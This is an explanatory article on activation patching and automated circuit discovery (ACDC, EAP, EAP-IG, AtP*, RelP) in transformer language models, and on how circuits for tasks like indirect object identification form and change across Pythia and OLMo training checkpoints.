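# Repeating activation patching and automated circuit discovery across training checkpoints

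## What does activation patching measure, and why repeat it at every checkpoint?

Activation patching tests which parts of a neural network affect its output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, replaces a single internal value with the value from a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, that part of the model carried information the answer depends on. The technique, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually apply it to a finished model, but developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, and the same experiment works on any of them.

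### What there is to patch

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token. Each layer has two kinds of component, which read from the residual stream and add their output back to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token, then copies over a transformed mixture of their information based on those weights. An MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that token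 is more likely to come next.

Much of this work relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs are added together. A researcher can therefore replace one head's contribution to the sum without changing the outputs of the other heads in that layer. Later layers then compute on the altered sum.

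### One prompt pair from start to finish

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and the right continuation is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and a simple rule solves it, which is to give the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task, partly because a single-token answer is easy to score. It reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because it counts a prompt as solved only when the right name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name.

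The usual patching metric is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56, and a difference of 3.56 means the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a computation that establishes that a name should come next, cancels out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference over plain probability, which can fail to reveal components that push against the right answer, as some heads in GPT-2 small do on this task.

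Patching needs a pair of prompts. In TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked example for an open-source interpretability library, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt is identical except that the second "John" becomes "Mary", which reverses the right answer. The metric stays fixed throughout as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The experiment then takes three runs:

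1. The clean run. The model reads the clean prompt and the researcher saves every activation. The logit difference is 3.337.
2. The corrupted run. The model reads the corrupted prompt and now favours "John". The logit difference is −3.202.
3. The patched run. The model reads the corrupted prompt again, but when the computation reaches, say, head 6 of layer 8 (written 8.6, counting from zero), the researcher discards that head's output and inserts the saved one from the clean run. Everything after layer 8 computes as normal.

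Head 8.6 is one of four that Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads. They pick up information at the second mention of the repeated name and pass it to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from that name. After the patch, the later heads receive a signal to avoid "John" in a sentence that repeats "Mary". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the logit difference rises to −2.202. The raw effect of the patch is

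raw effect = LD(patched) − LD(corrupted) = −2.202 − (−3.202) = 1.0

where LD stands for logit difference. The normalised effect divides this by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

normalised effect = [LD(patched) − LD(corrupted)] / [LD(clean) − LD(corrupted)] = 1.0 / 6.539 ≈ 0.15

On this scale, 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. A negative value means the patch pushed the model further towards the wrong name, and a value above 1 means the patched model favoured the correct name more strongly than it did in the clean run.

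A single prompt pair gives an unreliable measurement. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* notes that GPT-2 small favours "John" over "Mary" by about one logit regardless of the sentence, roughly a third of the total logit difference. Averaging over two versions of each sentence, with the names' roles swapped, cancels this bias. The TransformerLens demo does this with eight prompts and gets average logit differences of 3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. It then repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads. Only a few matter much: some early heads that detect the repeated name (heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9), a middle group around head 8.6 that moves the result to the final token, and a few late heads that directly affect the output.

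What a patch can detect depends on how the two prompts differ. As Nanda explains in *How to Think About Activation Patching*, any prompt triggers many computations at once. Most of them are identical for both prompts in a close pair, so exchanging activations doesn't change them. Patching the pair above therefore isolates the choice between the names, but it can't show how GPT-2 small recognises that the sentence calls for a name, or what head 8.6 does on other kinds of text.

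### The two directions

The example restored a clean activation in a corrupted run, which tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring back the right answer. A researcher can also insert a corrupted activation into a clean run and measure how much of the logit difference disappears, which tests whether the activation is necessary to keep the right answer. The natural score is then the drop in logit difference, LD(clean) − LD(patched), divided by the same denominator.

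These experiments can give different results for the same heads. If two heads feed a third that needs both inputs to be right, restoring one of the two in a corrupted run doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still wrong, while corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the answer. If the third head can work from either input, restoring one is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting one does no visible harm.

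GPT-2 small contains something close to the either-input arrangement. Its name mover heads copy the right name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally don't do this job took over. A researcher who had run only that test would have wrongly concluded that the name movers barely mattered.

This kind of knockout is called an ablation. It removes a component's contribution by overwriting its output with a replacement activation, which can come from a paired prompt, but can also be zero or an average over many prompts. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, and suggested that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about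 which name is repeated.

### From single heads to circuits

Patching heads one at a time can identify heads that matter, but it doesn't show how they connect, and it can miss some. Zhang and Nanda patched each head of GPT-2 small using the name-swapping corruption described above, and flagged every head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. With logit difference as the metric, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers.

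To find which connections matter for a task, researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge carries one component's output to a later component's input. Because components communicate through the shared residual stream, nearly every component has an edge to nearly every later one. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another, while all other receivers still get the sender's original output. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output by hand and found 26 heads. Together, these heads roughly follow the rule a person would write down, which is to find the repeated name, suppress attention to it, and copy the remaining name. Automated methods now do the search, either by patching edges one at a time (ACDC)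 or by estimating all the effects at once from gradients (EAP).

Researchers test a proposed circuit by measuring its faithfulness, the share of the model's task performance that remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Wang and colleagues' circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's score of 3.56, which makes it 87% faithful. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because Wang and colleagues overwrote whole heads with averages, while Tigges and colleagues overwrote edges with activations from a name-swapped prompt.

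More than one circuit can be highly faithful to the same model. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer. Its score differed from the full model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for their preferred circuit. The simpler circuit's flaws appeared only when they removed further heads from both the circuit and the model and compared what was left. Their preferred circuit also failed the hardest version of this check, in which they searched for the removals that would make the circuit and the model differ most. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. If several circuits are highly faithful at one checkpoint, finding a different circuit at the next is weak evidence that the model has changed.

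### Checkpoints, and the reason to use them

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so they can resume training after a crash, and most publish only the last one, if they publish any. Studies of training therefore rely on a few model families whose developers also released intermediate checkpoints.

Circuit researchers have relied most on Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI. Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints. The first 11 are at step 0 and at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and the other 143 are at every thousandth step up to 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the evenly spaced checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. This spacing is coarse for studying how name mover heads form, because Tigges and colleagues found that they form between about 2 and 8 billion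 tokens into training, a period that contains roughly four checkpoints.

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are larger and more recent. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all intermediate checkpoints for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and they name Marin and Apertus as projects that are similarly open about their development stages. OLMo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage alone, compared with 300 billion in total for Pythia. Its developers then switched to different data for a second stage and again for a third, so a curve through all its checkpoints reflects changes in the training data as well as the amount of training.

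Analyzing only the final weights shows how a trained model does a task, but not how it learned to do it that way. Repeating the analysis across checkpoints can show when a mechanism first appears and whether it appears together with the ability. Heads that form long after the model can already do the task cannot be what first made it possible. Repeating the analysis can also reveal when one component replaces another. In one small Pythia model, Tigges and colleagues found that a head began acting as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, while performance on the task held steady. An analysis of only the finished model would have missed that head's earlier role. Repetition also matters in practice because companies continue training models after deployment, and an explanation that holds for one set of weights may not hold for the next.

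All of these uses assume that patching scores from early and late checkpoints measure the same quantity. Running an identical script on all 154 checkpoints doesn't guarantee this, because a patching score depends on everything downstream of the patched head as well as on the head itself. Head 8.6 could write exactly the same vectors at two checkpoints and score higher at the later one because the name movers that use its signal had formed in between.

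The scale of the metric also changes during training. The clean and corrupted averages are 7.1 logits apart in the finished GPT-2 small, but almost equal in a model that has not yet learned the task. If they are 0.1 logits apart, a patch that shifts the metric by 0.05 logits has a normalised effect of 0.5, the same as a patch that shifts it by 3.55 logits in the finished model.

The meaning of the replacement activation also changes between checkpoints. Swapping in an activation from the corrupted prompt removes information about the repeated name only if the head already encodes it. Early in training, the clean and corrupted activations may be almost the same, so the swap has almost no effect. An average over prompts changes as the model's typical activations change. A zero replacement stays fixed, but it can do more damage as later layers come to depend on the head's average output, even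 if the head contributes nothing new to the task.

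## How do automated methods score every connection in a model?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by choosing which connections to test. Automated methods score every connection, or edge, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The number is so high because each attention head has three inputs, each with its own incoming edges. Two of the inputs, the queries and keys, determine the head's attention weights. The third, the values, holds the information the head copies.

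### ACDC: patch each edge in turn

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the manual search into an algorithm, ACDC. The researcher supplies clean prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. The search then goes as follows:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save every activation. The working circuit starts out as the whole model.
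2. Begin at the output and take the edges that enter it one by one, starting with those from the last layers.
3. Remove an edge provisionally by giving the receiver the sender's saved corrupted activation. All edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
4. Compare the predictions with those of the intact model. If this removal has moved them further away by less than τ, discard the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
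5. Move back to the next component and repeat, until the search reaches the input.

Conmy and colleagues measure the distance between predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. An edge is dropped if

KL(circuit without the edge) − KL(current circuit) < τ

where each KL compares the circuit's predictions with the full model's. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total. With τ = 0.05, ten removals that each add 0.03 would all pass, and together they would add 0.3.

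ACDC tests each edge in the partly pruned model, so if either of two edges can make up for the loss of the other, it removes one and keeps the other. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the tests, and the order did affect the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments.

Automated methods had their best-known success on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five component types in the circuit they had identified.

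On IOI, ACDC tended to miss the heads that work against the right answer. Removing such a head raises the logit difference, so a rule that discards whatever the task doesn't need will discard it. ACDC never recovered these heads with logit difference as the metric, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very small thresholds. The results also depended heavily on the replacement activation. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones, but recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros.

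### EAP: estimate all the patches at once

ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Nanda proposed a shortcut called attribution patching, which uses a linear approximation to estimate the effect of a patch. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this method to edges, a variant called edge attribution patching (EAP).

Suppose a sender u outputs the vector z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one. The receiver v reads an input x, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Patching the edge from u to v changes that input to x + (z′ − z). If L(x) is the metric as a function of the receiver's input, a Taylor expansion gives

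L(x + z′ − z) = L(x) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(x) + terms in higher powers of (z′ − z)

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, a list of how fast the metric changes with each entry of x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Dropping the higher terms leaves the estimated effect of the patch:

EAP score = (z′ − z) · ∇L(x)

If the sender's output changes by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (−2, 1), the score is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. EAP predicts that the patch will lower the logit difference by 1.2.

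The saving comes from how this formula splits up. The change (z′ − z) depends only on the sender, and the gradient depends only on the receiver. Since x is a plain sum, a small change in one sender's contribution affects the metric exactly as the same change in x would, so all the edges entering a receiver share one gradient. Three passes therefore collect everything:

- A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z′ for every sender.
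- A forward pass on the clean prompt gives z for every sender.
- A backward pass from the clean metric gives the gradient at every receiver. This is the same calculation that trains neural networks. It works back from the output by the chain rule and produces the gradient at each intermediate value along the way.

The remaining step is one dot product per edge, which takes very little compute. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes. He estimated a 30,000-fold reduction in compute for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads.

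Nanda found the straight-line assumption decent for small changes, such as patching the output of a single head, and bad for large ones, such as patching the whole residual stream. The assumption also rules out KL divergence as the metric. The KL divergence between the model and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient on the clean prompt is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

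### EAP-IG: average the gradient along the way

The same problem can affect individual edges under any metric. Take a head that divides its attention between two tokens. Its weight on the right one is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the difference a between the two tokens' attention scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that the metric is equal to this weight:

L(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

On the clean prompt a = 6 and the weight is 0.998. On the corrupted prompt a = −6 and the weight is 0.002. Patching in the corrupted value therefore changes the metric by −0.995, almost the whole available range. But the curve is nearly flat at a = 6, where its slope is only 0.00247, so EAP estimates

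(−6 − 6) × 0.00247 ≈ −0.03

This is about 3% of the true effect. A researcher ranking edges by score would probably throw this one away.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by borrowing integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each input word matters. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m evenly spaced points between the corrupted and the clean input. With m = 5 the example works out like this:

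| Point a | −3.6 | −1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of L | 0.026 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

The average slope is 0.082, and −12 × 0.082 ≈ −0.98, which is close to the true effect of −0.995. The method works here because the total change in a function equals its average slope times the distance covered. Five points don't always estimate the effect this closely. If the corrupted value were 0 instead of −6, the true effect would be −0.50 and EAP-IG would give −0.35, which is still far closer than EAP's −0.015.

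In a real model, EAP-IG blends the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network. It runs the model on each blend and takes the gradients there:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × [sum over k = 1, …, m of the receiver's gradient at blend k]

Blend k lies a fraction k/m of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The last blend is the clean prompt, so m = 1 gives ordinary EAP. The input moves in a straight line, but an activation deep inside the network may not, so the average for a single edge is no longer guaranteed to approach the true effect, even with many points. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks, found little change beyond 3, and chose 5. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is not zero on the blended inputs.

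They also tested a method that uses less compute because it averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. It would fail in the example above, where the curve is flat at both ends. But EAP-IG outperformed it on only one of six tasks. Edges with a large effect and a gradient near zero at both ends may therefore be uncommon, at least in GPT-2 small on simple tasks.

### AtP\* and the components that gradients miss

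Missing a component is more serious than falsely flagging one, because a researcher can check the flagged components with activation patching but has no reason to look at the rest. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for these false negatives in attribution patching of individual components, including single neurons and each head's queries and keys. They found two kinds and corrected for both in a method they call AtP\*.

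Attention saturation is the problem in the example above. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, its attention barely changes in response to small changes in its queries and keys, even if a full patch would redirect it completely. AtP\* corrects for this by calculating the change in attention weights exactly. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, computes the resulting attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. It treats only the part of the model after the attention weights as linear. In the example, this gives exactly −0.995. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

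Cancellation arises when a component affects the output along several paths. Suppose a head raises the metric by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.1. If the linear approximation estimates the indirect reduction as 1.0 instead of 0.9, the two effects cancel and the head appears to do nothing. To reduce this problem, AtP\* runs an extra backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate is 1.0. In a 12-layer model where the other estimates are all zero, the scaled average is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the head no longer appears irrelevant.

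In a test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the attention correction. The evidence for the cancellation explanation is more mixed. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of the three worst misses that the layer-blocking method repaired. In two cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as cancellation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

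They recommend using the estimates to choose which components to test, then running activation patching on the top-ranked ones. They also patch random subsets of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large an overlooked effect could be.

### RelP: replace the gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a quantity computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This older technique passes a network's output score backwards and divides it among the components of each layer by fixed rules, many of which aim to keep the total constant. For transformers, the rules hold certain quantities fixed during the backward pass, including the attention weights and the factor that rescales the residual stream before it enters each component. This removes much of the curvature that makes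 gradients unreliable, and the method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. On 100 IOI prompt pairs, the improvement over attribution patching was largest for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with exact patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. But because the attention weights are fixed, a component gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how the S-inhibition heads work. Researchers also have to choose suitable rules for each model architecture.

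A more recent method, from *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use corrupted prompts. It computes gradients with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, finds the directions these gradients share, and ranks components by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, its rankings were about as good as those from EAP and its variants, or better. But it ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, not edges, so it doesn't show which components are connected.

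### From scores to a circuit

ACDC returns a circuit directly, but the gradient methods return a score for every edge, so researchers must then choose which edges to keep. Syed and colleagues kept the k edges with the highest absolute scores. Ignoring the sign keeps components that push the model away from the right answer, which also contribute to its behavior.

The trouble with a simple cut-off is that it can leave gaps. If a circuit contains an edge leaving a head but none entering it, everything the head reads is corrupted, so its output carries nothing from the clean prompt. Hanna and colleagues delete such dead ends, and to avoid creating so many of them they build the circuit greedily:

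1. Start with only the output.
2. Among all edges that lead into something already in the circuit, add the one with the highest absolute score, along with its sender.
3. Repeat until the circuit has n edges, then delete any component that has no incoming or no outgoing edges.

They then measure the circuit's faithfulness as a normalised score:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

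where each term is the average metric for the circuit, for the full model on corrupted prompts, or for the full model on clean prompts. They repeated this for sizes from 30 edges up to 1,000, and up to 2,000 if nothing smaller was faithful. To compare tasks, they used the smallest circuit that reached 85%.

The result is the smallest circuit along one ranking, which may not be the smallest that exists. Finding the smallest overall would require comparing an astronomical number of edge combinations. The ranking is also imperfect because each score measures the effect of removing one edge from an otherwise intact model, while isolating a 1,000-edge circuit in GPT-2 small removes 97% of the edges at once. If two edges can substitute for each other, both can score near zero even though the task needs one of them.

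Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps the whole list of scores, which he calls a soft circuit, instead of applying a cut-off. He compares two lists by the correlation between their rankings. He used this to compare variants of an addition task in one model, but the method also suits comparing checkpoints. A tiny change in score can move an edge across a cut-off and so into or out of the circuit, but it barely changes a rank correlation. One drawback is that the correlation covers all the edges, most of which hardly matter for the task.

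### How close do the estimates come to exact patching?

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which researchers had already traced a circuit by hand, and measured how well each method separated the edges in that circuit from the rest. EAP did better on two of the three. Yet when they compared EAP's scores with exact patching on one of these tasks, completing Python documentation in a small transformer, EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by roughly a factor of two. In the worst cases they examined, the edge came from the token embeddings and the metric followed a curve as the activation moved from clean to corrupted, so the slope at the start was misleading.

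A method can approximate patching badly and still find most of the right edges if it ranks the important ones near the top. The hand-made circuits also contain errors, so agreement with them is only limited evidence that a method is correct. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges EAP kept.

Hanna and colleagues tested faithfulness instead of agreement with earlier circuits. They scored every edge of GPT-2 small on six tasks with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, then built circuits from each set of scores. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. The circuits differed more than this suggests:

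- On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, and at 100 and 200 edges the removal of dead ends left nothing at all.
- On naming the country for a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

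EAP-IG's advantage came from the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes matter most and where its ranking agreed better with that of exact patching than EAP's did. Across all edges, its ranking agreed less well than EAP's, and its average error was only slightly smaller. The study also shows that sharing components with a known circuit does not make a circuit faithful. The smallest EAP circuit to include 90% of the components in the hand-made IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%.

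Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each method, they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, plotted faithfulness against size, and measured the area between that curve and a perfect score of 1, so a smaller area is better. They also trained a small model to carry out IOI with a circuit they knew in advance. For that model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

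| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

EAP-IG performed best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 small but did far worse than its approximations on Qwen, and it ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues offer two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it scores each edge on its own, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together. The second reason can't explain the gap alone, since EAP-IG also scores edges one at a time and got 0.02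 where exact patching got 0.49 (lower is better). Either way, closely matching exact patching scores does not guarantee a good circuit.

For GPT-2 small on IOI, the benchmark appears to contradict Hanna and colleagues, who found that EAP did much worse than exact patching. The likely reason is that the benchmark gives small circuits little weight. A circuit of 1,000 edges has about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 small, so all circuits up to that size take up only 3% of the horizontal axis. A method whose faithfulness fell short by 0.4 over that whole range would lose only about 0.012 from its score. A method can therefore score almost perfectly and still do poorly on small circuits, which are the ones researchers want to interpret.

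All these comparisons used finished models, so they don't show whether the approximations are equally accurate at early checkpoints. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well. The choice of method still matters a great deal. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same examples in five models and found that their scores were only weakly correlated.

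## What have repeated circuit analyses found?

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues published the first large analysis of circuits during pretraining, which searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Later studies followed OLMo models, or tracked finished models as they learned something new. Most of these studies found that a model acquires the parts it needs for a simple task early in training and then keeps replacing individual parts. The studies seem to disagree about whether circuits become more stable as training continues.

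### The design of the Pythia study

Tigges and colleagues chose four tasks that even small models can learn:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI)**, with 70 prompts.
- **Gendered pronouns**, with 70 prompts. After "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't", the model should prefer "he" to "she".
- **Greater-Than**, with 200 prompts that call for a later year.
- **Subject–verb agreement**, with 200 prompts. After "The keys on the cabinet", it should prefer "are" to "is".

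The metric for the first two tasks is the logit difference. The other two tasks have several right answers, so their metric is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones.

At each checkpoint, they scored every edge with EAP-IG, then used a binary search to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, considering only circuits with up to 5% of the model's edges. A binary search tests a middle size, uses the result to discard half the remaining range, and repeats. It is sure to find the smallest size only if adding edges never makes a circuit that meets the 80% threshold fall below it. Otherwise, the reported size depends partly on which sizes the search tested.

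"LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale" left the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models out of its circuit search because the search would have taken too much compute, even with EAP-IG. The paper also warns that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful.

### When the components appear

Models of different sizes learned each task after a similar number of tokens, and all but the smallest reached about the same final performance. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models had learning curves more like that of the 160 million parameter model.

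Tigges and colleagues suspected that the timing depends on when certain attention heads form. They tracked name movers and three other kinds:

- Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.
- Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11".
- Copy suppression heads lower the score of a token that appeared earlier and that the model is already likely to predict.

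Each kind of head has a test that scores how strongly a head behaves that way. The scores of all heads in the circuit were added up at each checkpoint, and the total was tracked over training.

Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and the ability to do Greater-Than followed immediately. Successor heads emerged at about the same time. Name movers formed during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are responsible for the new abilities. The timing fits that conclusion, and path patching confirmed that heads of these kinds contribute to the tasks. But the total for each kind of head counts only heads inside the circuit, so it can rise when an existing head enters the circuit without changing.

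Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the timing in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total. The main comparison covers up to ten checkpoints per model, and Xu used attention patterns instead of patching to find the heads. The test input was 2,000 sequences of random tokens, each containing a pair AB and, later, a second A. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, it attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an ordinary position.

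By this test, at least three induction heads had formed by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. These figures are imprecise because the checkpoints are far apart. For Pythia, the main comparison has no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate check at about 2.1 billion, Xu found that the strongest head already attended to B about 125 times as strongly as to an ordinary position, which fits the 2 billion that Tigges and colleagues report. For OLMoE, the earliest published checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens.

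Other heads kept changing long after the induction heads formed. Many became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. In OLMo 1B, the share of such heads rose from 7.4% at 117 billion training tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion. A circuit analysis that spans this period therefore compares checkpoints in which most heads attend very differently.

Factual recall also develops over a longer period. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B on 160 facts at 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and again at the end of training. The model reached 80% accuracy by 104 billion tokens on questions whose answer is a place, such as the capital of Canada. It took until 293 billion tokens to reach 80% on questions whose answer is a person's name, such as who directed a film.

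### Heads change after the ability has formed

In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 stopped working as a name mover at 30 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues saw a similar change among the successor heads. The main one, head 5.9, lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, as head 11.0's grew stronger. Performance on both tasks held steady.

The tests for these two kinds of head use the model's weights, not its behaviour on the task. The name-mover test passes a name's representation through the head's weights and checks whether the same name is among the five highest resulting logits. This simulates what the head would write if it gave the name its full attention. The score can therefore show that head 4.6 lost the ability to copy names, but not how much the model relied on that head before or after.

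Xu tested whether the same induction heads persist through training by screening all heads at every checkpoint and comparing the first set that passed with the final set. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. These sets contain only a few heads, so one head can change the result a lot. Similar values can also result from different changes. OLMo lost no induction heads; it started with one and gained two. Pythia and OLMoE lost some of their strongest early heads. In OLMoE, the two leading heads' attention to the induction target fell from more than 150 times their attention to an ordinary position to 3 times or less.

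Xu then zeroed the outputs of the heads that had lost the pattern. In Pythia, this had lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by 10.2 percentage points when the heads first formed, but made no real difference at the end of training, by which time the heads had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, zeroing the corresponding heads still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end, when the intact models' accuracy was only about 4–5%. One of these heads, head 6.1, no longer attended like an induction head, yet zeroing it alone lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It now attended to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is an earlier step of the same computation.

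A head can therefore fail the test for its old role and still matter for the task. The OLMoE result also shows that screening for one attention pattern can miss part of a circuit. Xu had only one training run of each model, so another run could involve different heads, and perhaps the outcomes would occur at different rates.

Hakimi and colleagues found a similar turnover for factual recall, again without patching. They judged that patching 40 checkpoints of a 7 billion parameter model would take too much compute, so they used information flow routes instead. This method starts from the predicted token and works backwards. At each step, it keeps only the components that contribute more than a set amount to the vector they feed into, then does the same for whatever those components read. It needs no corrupted prompts. They add that it avoids self-repair, in which other components make up for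 an ablated one, because it ablates nothing.

The disadvantage is that a large contribution isn't necessarily a causal one, since a head can add a large vector that later components don't use. The routes also include components that the model would use for almost any sentence, because there is no corrupted prompt to compare with. Hakimi and colleagues handled this by giving each head one of five roles. General heads were active on more than 10% of all tokens, entity heads mainly on subjects and answers, relation heads on the answers to one type of question, and fact heads on the answer to a particular question. The rest were inactive.

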